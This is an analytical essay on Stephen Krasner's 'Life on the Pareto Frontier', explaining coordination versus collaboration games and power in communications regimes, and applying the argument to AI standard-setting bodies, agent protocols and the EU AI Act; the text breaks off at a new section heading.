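# Krasner's "Life on the Pareto Frontier" and the Conflict over Who Gains from AI Coordination

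## The argument and the game behind it

In "Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier", published in *World Politics* in 1991, the American political scientist Stephen Krasner examined how states came to share rules for radio, telecommunications and satellites, and why in some areas they never did. He argued that several workable agreements were usually available in communications. States preferred any of them to none but disagreed over which to adopt, and national power decided the matter. Most scholars of the time instead explained such rules as the solution to a common problem, in which states did badly when they acted separately and a well-designed institution let all of them do better. Krasner thought this explanation missed what the states had been fighting about. Artificial intelligence raises the same question of which rules to adopt, since governments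 and companies need some common rules and will not all gain equally from any one set.

### Regimes as remedies for market failure

The dispute belongs to the study of international regimes. Most of the field adopted the definition in Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), which describes a regime as the set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in a given area. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct, and norms are rights and obligations. Rules require or forbid specific actions, and procedures are the usual ways of making collective decisions. A change of rules or procedures happens within a regime, but a change of principles or norms creates a new one. States can disagree about which has happened. When trade rules in the 1970s gave poorer countries special treatment, industrial countries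 called it a temporary departure, while Third World representatives saw a new principle of redistribution.

Regimes are a puzzle because no world government makes states obey them. According to an older answer, hegemonic stability theory, one dominant state supplies the rules, and they decay as its power fades. Robert Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, objected that this explained only the supply of regimes. He asked why states would want them at all, and answered with the economics of market failure. Market failure here means a situation in which self-interested choices leave all parties worse off than they could have been.

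Keohane started from the economist Ronald Coase's result that parties whose actions harm one another can bargain to an efficient outcome if the law fixes who is liable, information is perfect and bargaining costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions. Keohane argued that a regime is worth having to the extent that it supplies some of what is missing, whether a rough framework of liability, better information or lower bargaining costs. A regime does this for many agreements at once. For instance, a deal between the United States, Japan and the European Community to cut one tariff fell under the wider rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

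*Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a review of the field by Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), explains how this changes a state's calculations. Monitoring makes a state that cheats more likely to be caught. Agreed standards give governments a basis for judging one another's reputations, and a state that breaks its word on one issue may have more trouble finding partners on the next.

### The prisoner's dilemma

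The standard model of market failure is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two states each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate (say, by keeping tariffs low) or defect (by raising them). In the table, state A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B faces the same choice, so both defect and each ends up with 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation would give each state 3, so mutual defection falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can gain unless another loses. Economists call the outcomes on the frontier efficient.

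A promise to cooperate does not help much, because each state can see that the other would gain by breaking it. Repetition can help. Suppose the two states play this game indefinitely and each answers a defection by defecting permanently. A state that cheats gains one extra point immediately but loses two in every later round. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile for any state that values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If cheating goes undetected for two rounds, the state collects the extra point twice before the punishment begins, and the threshold rises to about 58%. Monitoring that exposes cheating one round sooner thus makes cooperation possible between states that would otherwise be too impatient for it. Keohane's theory assigns this kind of work to regimes, and it matters in situations like the prisoner's dilemma.

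### Two formats, two efficient agreements

Krasner claimed that communications seldom looked like this. Two states might instead have to choose a technical format for equipment on either side of a border. State A prefers format X and state B prefers format Y, perhaps because each state's manufacturers already build for the format it prefers. If the formats do not match, the equipment does not work.

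| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both states use X, B would prefer that both used Y, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. If both use Y, A would likewise prefer X but would lose by switching alone. Both matches are therefore Nash equilibria. Both are also efficient, because moving from X to Y gives B one more point but takes one from A, and moving to a mismatch hurts both.

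Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. In the GameTheory.net glossary entry *Battle of the Sexes*, a couple want to spend the evening together, but he prefers the boxing match and she prefers the opera. In pure coordination, by contrast, the parties need to make matching choices but do not care which match they reach. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is close to pure coordination for a country building its first roads. The dispute over the formats is a distributional conflict, meaning that the parties disagree over which efficient outcome to adopt because each prefers a different one.

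The format game has one more equilibrium, in which both states choose at random. Suppose A picks X with probability *p*. B then expects 2*p* from choosing X and 3(1 − *p*) from choosing Y. B will randomize only if these are equal, which happens at *p* = 3/5. By the same reasoning for A, B must pick Y with probability 3/5. The states then match on X in 3/5 × 2/5 = 24% of cases and on Y in another 24%, for a total of 48%. In 36% of cases each picks its own favourite, and in the remaining 16% each picks the other's. The expected payoff to each state is 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.2.

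That is well below the 2 that either state would get from its less-preferred match. Each state would rather concede than remain in this stand-off, but would prefer that the other concede. A fair solution is to toss a coin and abide by the result, which would give each state 2.5 on average. But a state that expects to get its own format anyway has no reason to accept the toss, because it expects 3 without it.

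### Why the agreement holds and the choice stays contested

Nine years before Krasner's article, Arthur Stein (1982) separated these two kinds of problem in *Coordination and Collaboration*. He described the prisoner's dilemma as a dilemma of common interests, because the parties want to reach a particular outcome but cannot get there by acting independently. He called games like the choice of format dilemmas of common aversions, because the parties agree on what they want to avoid, and perhaps on nothing else. States deal with common interests through collaboration, which needs formal rules and some way to detect cheating and secure compliance. They deal with common aversions through coordination, which may need only a convention.

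Stein wrote that coordination is self-enforcing in the strict sense that a state that departs from the agreement suffers at once from its own departure, without anyone retaliating. The format game meets this condition, because if B abandons X, it loses 2 points immediately even if A does nothing. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not, because the defector gains a point immediately and suffers only if the other state later retaliates.

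Hasenclever and colleagues point out that nobody has a reason to cheat secretly on a coordination agreement, so a state that breaks one does so in public, to show that it dislikes how the agreement divides the gains. In the format game, B's threat to walk out has some force because A would lose 3 points, although B would also lose 2. Since breaches are public, an inspectorate would have little to do. The parties need an organisation to give them information about one another's intentions, but even with perfect information B would still want Y.

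The analysis so far tacitly assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco, a realist critic of Keohane whose work Hasenclever and colleagues also review, argued that states also care about their competitors' gains, because a competitor may turn them into capabilities or bargaining power. If B in the format game subtracts some fraction of A's payoff from its own, matching on X is worth 2 minus three times that fraction to B. Once the fraction passes two thirds, B prefers a mismatch, so the agreement no longer enforces itself between sufficiently bitter rivals. Krasner's argument does not require such rivalry, since A and B want different formats even when each cares only about its own payoff, but it does require any rivalry to stay limited.

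### How market-failure analysis hides power

Krasner's objection to the market-failure account follows from where each game starts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the states begin with 1 each and could have 3 each. Somebody who thinks of a good enough institution can make at least one party better off at no one's expense and can hope to persuade everyone by argument, so intelligence looks like the scarce resource. Intelligence doesn't help in this way on the frontier, because moving from (3, 2) to (2, 3) takes something from A, and A will resist however clever the proposal is. A scholar who treats every international problem as a market failure will therefore keep finding design problems and will seldom ask who could force whom to give way. As Krasner put it in a later piece that Hasenclever and colleagues quote, the basic issue is "where states will end up on the Pareto frontier".

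Hasenclever and colleagues attribute the blind spot to the prisoner's dilemma having a single Pareto-optimal outcome. Strictly, it has three, since any change from (4, 0) or (0, 4) would also leave the lone defector worse off. But mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both states prefer to mutual defection, so they have no competing agreements to argue over. Real negotiations rarely have only one such outcome. The review cites Geoffrey Garrett's study of the European Community's internal market, where several possible sets of rules would have produced almost the same total welfare, but member states backed different ones because each set divided the gains differently.

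Keohane took power into account. He wrote that any bargain depends on which party needs agreement more, and that regimes will give greater weight to the preferences of the powerful. He even allowed that strong states might rig the constraints beforehand, so that the whole process left matters worse than before. But he explicitly set aside the content of regimes and sought to explain how strong and extensive they were. Krasner asked whose terms regimes contained, and a theory of why states want some agreement does little to answer that question.

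Krasner still saw regimes as useful to states. Susan Strange had come close to treating them as a sham in 1982, when she argued that the concept obscured the underlying economic and power relationships. Krasner, who edited the volume in which she wrote, thought then that hers was probably the most common view among scholars of international relations. By 1991 he had moved somewhat towards her on power, but he maintained that all states would have been worse off without common rules for the airwaves. The format game supports this. A mismatch gives payoffs of (0, 0), and either match is better for both states, so an institution that brings them to the frontier helps both. But efficiency gives the institution no basis for recommending one match over the other.

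### What Krasner expected to find

Krasner's expectations depend on how evenly states share power and on what they disagree about. Where power is very unequal and states dispute the basic principles, he expected no regime at all, because strong states do as they please. He put radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites) in this category. Where power is more even and states face a pure coordination problem, they should form a regime with little conflict. If different agreements favour different states, they should still form a regime, since all want to avoid a mismatch, but the conflict will be sharp and relative bargaining power will settle the terms. A shift in power should then reopen the bargain, and in communications such shifts usually came with new technology.

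The expectation that no regime will form fits better with what Hasenclever and colleagues, following other theorists, call a suasion game, which has a single equilibrium that satisfies one player and leaves the other aggrieved. It does not follow from the format game, where even the strongest state gets 0 from a mismatch. If A instead received 3 from using X whatever B did, A would have no reason to negotiate, and B could only try to change A's mind with threats or promises. The outcome therefore depends heavily on A's outside option, meaning what it gets without an agreement. Anyone applying Krasner's scheme to a new case first needs to know how badly the strongest party needs the others to match it.

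One strength of these expectations is that they could be proved false. Terms that favoured weak states without a rise in their bargaining power would count against Krasner. So would a fight over shares that ended because somebody produced better information. But the test works only if the analyst measures power before looking at the outcome. An analyst who infers power from the outcome will always find that the powerful win. Krasner addressed this problem by specifying how states can use power in such a game, which is to decide who takes part, who moves first and what the payoffs are.

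## How power settles the choice, and Krasner's four communications cases

### Getting format X without persuading anyone

A state with enough power can keep another out of the negotiation. Hasenclever and colleagues, who reproduce Krasner's list of the uses of power, note that weaker states are often not invited. Suppose a third state, C, wants to match formats with its neighbours and does not mind which format they use. If A reaches C first and the two settle on X, B gets 0 if it stays with Y and 2 if it joins them, so it joins. If B had reached C first, they could have settled on Y, and A would have faced the same choice. Nobody coerces B at the end, and an observer who saw only the final vote would see unanimous support for X.

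A can get the same result without excluding B if it moves first. Once A has committed to X, B again compares 2 with 0 and follows. Krasner's condition is that B must believe A's choice is irrevocable. An announcement alone isn't enough, because if B responds by building for Y, A gets 2 by switching and 0 by standing firm, so A would switch. B can no longer safely ignore A's choice once switching would cost A more than 2, perhaps because A has already built the factories. States that lead in a technology can usually make such investments before anyone else. Moving first is risky, though, because B may have sunk just as much into Y in the meantime, and then neither will switch.

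A can also change the payoffs. It might attach a cost of 2 to B's use of Y by threatening a tariff on some unrelated export. This is issue linkage, which means tying a reward or penalty in one area to a party's choice in another. The game becomes:

| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | 3, 2 | 0, −2 |
| **A chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

B now prefers a match on X, worth 2, to a match on Y, worth 1. Matching on Y is still a Nash equilibrium, since B would drop from 1 to 0 by switching to X alone, but it is no longer efficient, because both states would gain by moving to X together. This fits Hasenclever and colleagues' account, in which the stronger state uses threats or promises until its favourite outcome is the only efficient equilibrium. Any penalty above 1 is enough for that, and a penalty above 3 makes X the better choice for B whatever A does.

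Promises work less well than threats with these numbers. B would want at least 1 point to accept X instead of Y, and A gains only 1 point from the switch, so paying B would use up A's whole gain. If a threat succeeds, A keeps the whole point, because A never has to carry it out. Krasner's category covers both promises and threats, although B would judge them very differently.

Krasner added that a party with a good outside option can get its way by credibly threatening to leave, and this leverage explains much of what happened in his cases.

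### Broadcasting and remote sensing

Radio waves cross borders whether or not the receiving government wants them to. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies broadcast into the Soviet bloc and defended the free flow of information as a principle. The Soviet Union and many developing countries held that a state may control what reaches its own population. The prospect of satellite television intensified the dispute. Hagelin (1981) recounts in *Prior Consent* that governments had worried since the early 1960s about the possibility of programmes being beamed directly into homes. Advocates of prior consent wanted broadcasters to obtain the receiving state's permission first.

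The two sides disagreed about a basic principle, and neither needed the other's cooperation to act on its own view. States with strong transmitters broadcast, and the Soviet Union, which could afford jamming stations, jammed the signals for much of the period. Poorer states could do little broadcasting or jamming. In 1982 a large majority in the United Nations General Assembly voted for principles under which satellite broadcasting required agreement with the receiving state, but the United States and several allies voted against them, and the resolution was not binding. No regime formed, as one would expect from Krasner's argument.

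Remote sensing followed a similar course. The United States began photographing the earth's surface from civilian satellites in 1972 and made the images widely available. Many of the photographed countries wanted a right to refuse, or at least a say in who received the images, partly because foreign companies might learn more about their minerals and crops than they knew themselves. But a satellite can photograph a country without connecting to any equipment there, and that country cannot easily interfere with it. In the format game, this is like A receiving 3 from X whatever B does, so B has nothing to withhold.

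Krasner again found no regime, though this is debatable. In 1986 the General Assembly adopted, by consensus, principles that gave a photographed country access to images of its territory on reasonable terms, but no veto. Krasner defines a regime by whether expectations converge, so these principles might count as a thin one. His claim about power holds in either case, because the satellite owners conceded very little.

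### Spectrum and telecommunications

Radio spectrum allocation differs from both because two stations on the same frequency can ruin each other's signals, so even the strongest state needs restraint from the others. According to Gorman's *International Broadcasting*, the International Radiotelegraph Conference of 1927 divided the spectrum by type of service and let each country regulate its own users. Under the system that developed around the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a state registered the frequencies it was using, and later users had to avoid interfering with them. This caused little conflict while there seemed to be enough spectrum for everyone, and Krasner treated the period before the 1970s as close to pure coordination.

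Satellites brought conflict over orbital positions and frequencies. The most useful satellites sit 35,786 kilometres above the equator, where they stay over a fixed point on the ground, and those that share frequencies must be spaced apart. Levy (1984), in *Institutional Perspectives on the Allocation of Space Orbital Resources*, reports that in 1971 only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch communications satellites into this orbit. The existing rules gave early arrivals almost automatic access. Levy quotes an Indian government adviser who complained that latecomers had to accept constraints, at their own expense, to protect existing networks. Developing countries asked for a plan that would reserve positions and frequencies for every country, including those that could not yet use them. At an ITU conference in 1979, they secured a resolution calling for further conferences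 to guarantee equitable access in practice.

The leverage behind that resolution came from the ITU's constitution, which opened membership to every state and gave each one vote. The industrial countries therefore could not ignore the demand altogether. Developing countries also had one vote each in the General Assembly, but a majority there on satellite broadcasting had achieved almost nothing. Their votes most likely gave them more bargaining power in the ITU because the industrial countries needed what it produced. A satellite operator without internationally recognised frequencies risks interference, whereas the operator of a remote-sensing satellite loses little when the General Assembly disapproves.

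In 1988 the ITU's members reached a compromise that gave every country at least one orbital position in certain frequency bands and left the most heavily used bands under the older procedure. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, Kai-Uwe Schrogl's later book on satellite communications confirms most of Krasner's "somewhat casual" observations. It adds that the dominant states had accepted egalitarian principles early on, assuming that only the detailed rules would matter, and that the weaker states later rallied around those principles. Krasner had concluded that earlier institutional choices imposed little constraint, but this episode and the voting rule suggest that they imposed somewhat more. However, Schrogl also found that the reforms would not have happened unless the weaker states' material position had improved.

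Levy, by contrast, thought the shortage of orbital positions was partly a matter of perception, because better technology would fit more satellites into the orbit. He pointed out that the ITU process had never denied a position to any member seeking one for a fixed satellite system. He admitted that rich countries had begun to worry too, since the American regulator had warned that it might not be able to grant every request. He thought that India, Indonesia and Brazil led the campaign because they wanted their own regional systems to compete with INTELSAT, the satellite organisation most countries shared, and that they played on poorer countries' fears to get support. He warned that a compromise could leave every participant worse off.

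If Levy was right about the technology, engineers could enlarge the resource states were dividing, and ingenuity could help more than Krasner allowed. But that would not have settled who got the best positions in the meantime. Levy's preferred remedy, explicit recognition for shared systems, would also have spared the early entrants much of the burden of reserving places for everyone.

The old arrangement in telecommunications suited nearly all the governments involved. For most of the twentieth century, a single carrier, usually a government department, ran each country's network. The carriers at either end of an international call provided it jointly and split the revenue, while ITU committees agreed on the standards that let the networks connect. New technology, especially satellites and computer networks, then made competing for this business attractive. The United States broke up its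 dominant telephone company, AT&T, in 1984, and Britain and Japan also began to admit competitors. American firms wanted to sell services abroad, but many other governments wanted to keep monopolies that brought in money.

The United States had the largest market and could open it on its own terms, but an American carrier still needed a foreign partner to complete international calls, so power was less one-sided than in remote sensing. The regime survived but shifted towards competition. New ITU regulations in 1988 let members make special arrangements outside the common rules. Governments later moved much of the subject into trade agreements, which changed who took part and which rules applied, and the ITU mattered less there.

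This case is the hardest of the four to read as a pure contest over shares. Monopolies tend to charge too much, so competition could have made callers in many countries better off, and some governments probably liberalised because they came to believe this. To that extent the change was a move towards the Pareto frontier, the kind of move that market-failure theory explains well. Krasner's account better explains why the United States pushed for the change and why the governments that profited from the monopolies resisted it.

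### How much four cases can prove

Hasenclever and colleagues complain that most research on regimes examines only cases in which a regime formed, which makes it impossible to tell what causes regimes to form. Krasner avoided this mistake by including failures, and two of his cases also change over time. The table shows his classification, with an added column showing whether the strongest states needed others to cooperate.

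| Case | Distribution of power | Main dispute | Did the strongest need others? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | Very unequal | Basic principles | No | No regime |
| Remote sensing | Very unequal | Basic principles | No | No regime |
| Spectrum before the 1970s | More even | Little | Yes | Regime, little conflict |
| Spectrum from the 1970s | More even | Who gets what | Yes | Regime, revised after conflict |
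| Telecommunications before the 1980s | More even | Little | Yes | Regime, little conflict |
| Telecommunications from the 1980s | More even | Who gets what | Yes | Regime, revised after conflict |

Wherever power was very unequal, states also disagreed about principles and the strongest could act alone, so nobody can tell from these cases which of the three prevented a regime. The spectrum dispute suggests that mutual need was the more important condition, because the regime survived a disagreement between first come, first served and equal entitlement, which are arguably rival principles too. The cases are also not independent, since many of the same governments fought over all four subjects in the same decades, often in the same organisation.

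Power also means something different in each case. It consists of transmitters and jammers in broadcasting, votes and launch capacity in the spectrum dispute, and market size in telecommunications. Each choice is sensible, but Krasner made all of them knowing how the disputes had turned out. He had held his earlier work to a stricter standard. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, recalls a 1976 article in which Krasner predicted that world trade would be most open while a dominant state was rising. He compared the prediction with six historical periods and reported that it held in only three. The communications article contains no comparable failure. Its cases illustrate the argument persuasively and show that distributional conflict can dominate an entire sector, but they can't establish how often it does so elsewhere.

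### What institutions can still do

Krasner granted in the article that his argument was "not logically inconsistent" with the market-failure account, as Keohane notes. Keohane suggests that the result could be called "distributionally sensitive institutionalism". The replies therefore concern how much institutions can do once states are fighting over shares of the gains.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, conceded that early institutionalist work had underemphasized distributional conflict, but argued that such conflict may make institutions more important. States facing several possible agreements can fail to settle on any, and an institution can supply what Keohane and Martin call a "constructed focal point", an outcome so prominent that each state expects the others to choose it. In the format game, for example, if a conference chair proposes Y and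 each player expects the other to comply, B gets 3 and even A gets 2, more than the 1.2 that each can expect from the stand-off.

But A will foresee this and want a chair who proposes X, so the contest shifts to the choice of chair, which power can also decide. The institutionalist reply is stronger where states fixed the procedure long before they knew whom it would favour, as they did with the ITU's voting rule.

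Keohane and Martin also argued that institutions can assure states that gains will even out over time. If A and B expect a long series of similar decisions, they can alternate between X and Y and average 2.5 points each, provided that somebody keeps track and neither quits while ahead. Alternating suits a conference that meets every few years better than a technical format that lasts for decades. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (2000), in *Integrating theories of international regimes*, describe related devices, such as trade preferences for poorer countries and review conferences at which disadvantaged members can press for corrections. They add that research had not yet established whether, and when, regimes ease worries about unequal gains. This reply leaves Krasner's claim that power shapes the terms largely intact, but it weakens his suggestion that institutions contribute little beyond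 stability.

Krasner had also ranked information well below power as an explanation. Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, built a formal model in which states face problems of distribution and information at once, and concluded that the two interfere with each other. In the format game, for example, suppose one format has a defect that takes 2 points from each state if both use it, and only B's engineers know which one. If the defect is in Y, B gets 2 from a match on X and only 1 from a match on Y, so it reports the truth. But if the defect takes only half a point, a match on even a defective Y gives B 2.5, compared with 2 for X, so B will blame X whatever its engineers found, and A will learn nothing from the report. B is reliably honest only when the defect takes more than the 1 extra point B normally gets from a match on Y.

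Morrow's central result is that an arrangement can deal with one of these problems but not both. Letting A decide, for example, ends the dispute but wastes what B knows. He also found that a coordination problem always has a solution in which one state leads, though such a leader is very different from a hegemon that supplies a public good. In the format game, the leader only has to choose a format, because the follower gains by matching it. These results support Krasner's view that better information will not resolve a conflict over shares. They also count against ranking information and power as separate explanations, since states may lack information because they are in conflict. The orbit dispute may be an example, because Levy took some of his evidence on congestion from INTELSAT, which had positions of its own to protect.

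In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber took Krasner's argument about power further. Suppose B and C already share format Y, which gives B 3 points, and A then persuades C to switch to X. B can stay with Y and get 0 or join the others and get 2. It joins voluntarily but ends up 1 point worse off than before. Gruber called A's advantage "go-it-alone power" because A and C can proceed without B, and doing so removes the arrangement B preferred. He argued that Mexico's leaders, for example, would have preferred no North American trade agreement at all, but sought one after the United States and Canada had made theirs.

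Moe makes a related point about domestic politics in *Power and Political Institutions*. People in a market can walk away from an arrangement they expect to lose from, so taking part is some evidence that they benefit. Citizens who lose a vote, however, have to live under the agencies the winners design, and the winners seldom compensate them because such bargains are hard to negotiate and enforce. Gruber's states fall somewhere between the two, because they can refuse to join but can no longer return to their original position by refusing.

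Gruber's argument does not contradict Krasner's account of power, but it weakens his reassuring claim that all parties would have been worse off without communications regimes. In the example with C, B's signature is evidence only that it preferred joining to being left out, which is worth 0. Krasner's claim is true by that comparison, but false if B compares joining with the 3 points it had before A approached C.

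## Who sets technical standards for AI

### Does anyone gain by breaking the rule?

Krasner's argument applies to AI only where states or companies face the kind of problem he described. Stein's distinction between coordination and collaboration provides a test: whether any party would gain by breaking a rule after agreeing to it. If none would, the hard part was choosing the rule, and power probably shaped the choice. If any would, the parties also face the enforcement problem that Keohane's theory addresses.

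A protocol for connecting AI agents fits Krasner's model well. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks by using other software, such as calendars and databases, and a protocol sets the format of the messages that pass between them. A company that departs from the protocol loses immediately because its agent can no longer connect. It might profit from adding features that work only with its own products, but it would still have to follow the core of the protocol. Before the protocol existed, each company would have preferred one that suited its own software.

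Krasner's argument only partly fits a risk-management standard, because it can help explain whose procedures became the standard but not whether companies carry them out. One example is ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on managing AI risks from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Companies benefit from such a standard because one set of procedures can satisfy customers and regulators in several countries, and a company that openly abandoned it would lose that benefit. But a company can also claim to follow the standard and skimp on the work. Suppose a company that follows the standard gains 3 points, after subtracting 1 point for testing. If it skips the tests, it gains 4 points if nobody notices and 0 if auditors catch it. Honest compliance is then the better choice only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 25%.

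A limit on dangerous AI capabilities mostly does not fit Krasner's model. If governments agree to stop companies from training models that could design biological weapons, a state that secretly allows it may gain a lead over the rest, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The agreement would hold more easily if each government believed that such a model might escape its developer's control, because a state that broke the limit would then endanger itself. States could also disagree about the form of the limit. A single ceiling at the level of today's best models would let other states catch up with the leaders, whereas a ban on new developers would preserve the leaders' advantage.

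Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, similarly distinguish two types of standards, though without using this game. The first type lets technologies work together, and companies write these standards with little prompting. The second limits harm to others and usually needs pressure from regulators or customers. Writing in 2025, they thought AI needed few standards of the first type because AI was unlike a railway gauge. That type has become more important since then as agent protocols have spread.

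The test may also explain why technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical standards in transnational bodies, while governments are much less willing to agree on global ethical standards in international organisations. *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben‐Seip, 2023) identifies this pattern and attributes it to differences in the members, the issues they discuss and the games they play. Experts on both sides lose if their equipment is incompatible, while governments that disagree about ethics can usually go on applying their own rules at home. The paper's empirical analysis is preliminary, however. The two settings differ in both members and issues, so the contrast alone can't show whether governments would cooperate as easily as experts if they were negotiating data formats.

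### How a standard divides the gains

A common standard requires the least change from those who already follow it. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, give the example of electrical plugs, which differ even among countries with the same voltage. A common plug would benefit safety and trade, but many countries would have to replace every socket. Likewise, an AI company that already keeps the records a new standard requires has little to change, while its competitor may have to rewrite software and retrain staff.

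Patents can turn the same advantage into a steady income, because the owner of a patented technique that a standard requires can charge its competitors royalties. Canayaz and Wang (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, warn that AI standards could help large companies with lobbying power acquire more of these "standard-essential" patents. They also point out that when a standard endorses one of two competing technologies, investments in that technology become more productive and investments in the other less so, and companies cannot easily recover what they have already spent.

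A standard can also build in one country's law. In the United States, regulators use a four-fifths rule as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring. If an employer selects half of its male applicants, it should select at least 40% of its female applicants. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that deploying a system that followed this rule would be illegal in Britain. For a British company, adopting the American rule as a common standard could therefore be worse than having no common standard, and the format game would no longer describe its position. An ISO/IEC report on bias avoided this sort of dispute by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not dealing directly with fairness.

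Canayaz and Wang tried to measure how standards affect companies. They collected AI standards from the main international committees and recorded which country held each committee's secretariat, which runs the committee's administration and can influence its agenda. Countries with growing AI industries may be keener to run committees, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Canayaz and Wang instead used the rotation of temporary members on the United Nations Security Council. They argue that this rotation makes committee members more or less sympathetic to the Council's permanent members, and so changes how many standards come out of committees that the permanent members lead.

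When the number of AI standards under American secretariats rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), the average American company's research spending rose by 0.24 standard deviations relative to companies from other countries with secretariats. Its capital investment rose by 0.08 relative to the same group, and by 0.15 relative to companies from countries without secretariats. Under British and French leadership, capital investment rose by 0.19. The effects also depended on the subject of the standards. An increase of one standard deviation in machine-learning standards raised capital investment by 0.22, while the same increase in privacy standards reduced research spending by 0.61. That reduction may hurt companies but benefit people who want their data protected.

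These results suggest that leading a committee helps companies at home, as one would expect from Krasner. But they depend on the assumption that Council rotation affects companies only through AI standards. Canayaz and Wang cite evidence that permanent members give more aid to countries that join the Council. If companies also win contracts through that aid, some of the effect does not come from standards.

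### Who takes part

By Büthe and Mattli's count, ISO and IEC produced about 80% of international product standards in 2010. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. The members are national standards bodies, which in most rich countries are private organisations. Each has one vote, so the United States formally has no more say than Luxembourg. A standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

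In practice, the people who draft a standard influence it most. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, chosen to cover as wide a range of views as possible. One estimated that a newcomer would need over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said large technology companies pay experts to work on standards for 80 hours a week, while civil society representatives struggle to find five hours. Delegations from poorer countries were smaller and often abstained. Some interviewees said large companies place experts on several national committees at once, which gives them a way to influence several countries' votes. Brookings' *Small yards, big tents* (2024) urges governments to widen participation but assigns most of the task to the standards bodies.

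Governments vote in the ITU, whose AI standards mainly cover the use of AI in networks. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC admit only European national bodies and give larger countries more weight in final votes. An American company can take part through a European subsidiary, but the American standards body has no vote.

Some of the most powerful companies hardly take part in formal standard-setting. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent, because it has no tradition of such work and its products don't need these standards to function. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, and companies that build advanced models prefer to work with faster industry groups and government AI institutes. They resemble the satellite owners in Krasner's remote-sensing case, who could act without the states they photographed. A seat on a standards committee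 gives less influence when the leading companies can ignore the committee's standards.

The Paris Call of November 2026 shows a similar limit. At a meeting hosted by France's President Macron, participants committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, supported by common technical standards, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counted six governments and ten companies among the signatories. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The lists may differ because, as Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported, the list remained open to new signatories.

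Neither the United States nor China signed, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussions. The signatories could agree on evaluation methods without them, but they would gain leverage only if those two countries needed to match the methods. The signatories may have some leverage over companies, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though their government did not. The commitment to publish test results in a standardised format is close to coordination, because results in an unusual format are harder to compare. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is different, since a company might save money by doing it badly. The declaration also sets no common limits on risk, as Stanciuc notes, so the hardest bargaining is still to come.

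### Who moves first

A company can set a standard before any formal body discusses one. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, 2026). In December 2025 it handed the protocol to the newly created foundation, in which its competitors also take part. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members by October 2026, including the Chinese company Ant Group. This membership shows that companies from rival countries want a say in the protocol's development, though not how many products use it.

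Anthropic moved first, as A did in the format game, but then gave up sole control. Its competitors had reason to fear that once they depended on the protocol, Anthropic would change it to suit its own products. Handing it to a shared organisation made that less likely and probably made the protocol easier to accept. Keohane thought institutions could provide this kind of reassurance. The bargaining continued, because each new version can again change who has to do the work of adapting. The July 2026 version changed how programs establish a connection, so some developers had to rewrite software.

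The European Union has tried to move first by law. Under its AI Act, a company that follows the relevant standards from CEN and CENELEC is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. The Union's large market gives foreign companies a reason to adopt these standards, and some may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels Effect. Its clearest example is the Union's data protection law, which has influenced company policies and regulation in at least 120 countries, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023).

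European bodies can also shape ISO standards through a formal process. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) describes a 1991 agreement under which CEN sometimes leads work on a new standard, for instance when European regulations impose specific requirements. If both CEN and ISO then approve the text, it becomes an international standard without further technical discussion at ISO. In AI, much of the influence has run from international bodies to European ones. Many of the European standards derive from ISO/IEC work, though European officials found some of that work inadequate for the AI Act.

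It is still uncertain whether the Brussels Effect will extend to AI. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Each postponement makes the Union's first move look easier to reverse, and gives companies more reason to wait and more time to lobby for different rules.

### Who changes the payoffs

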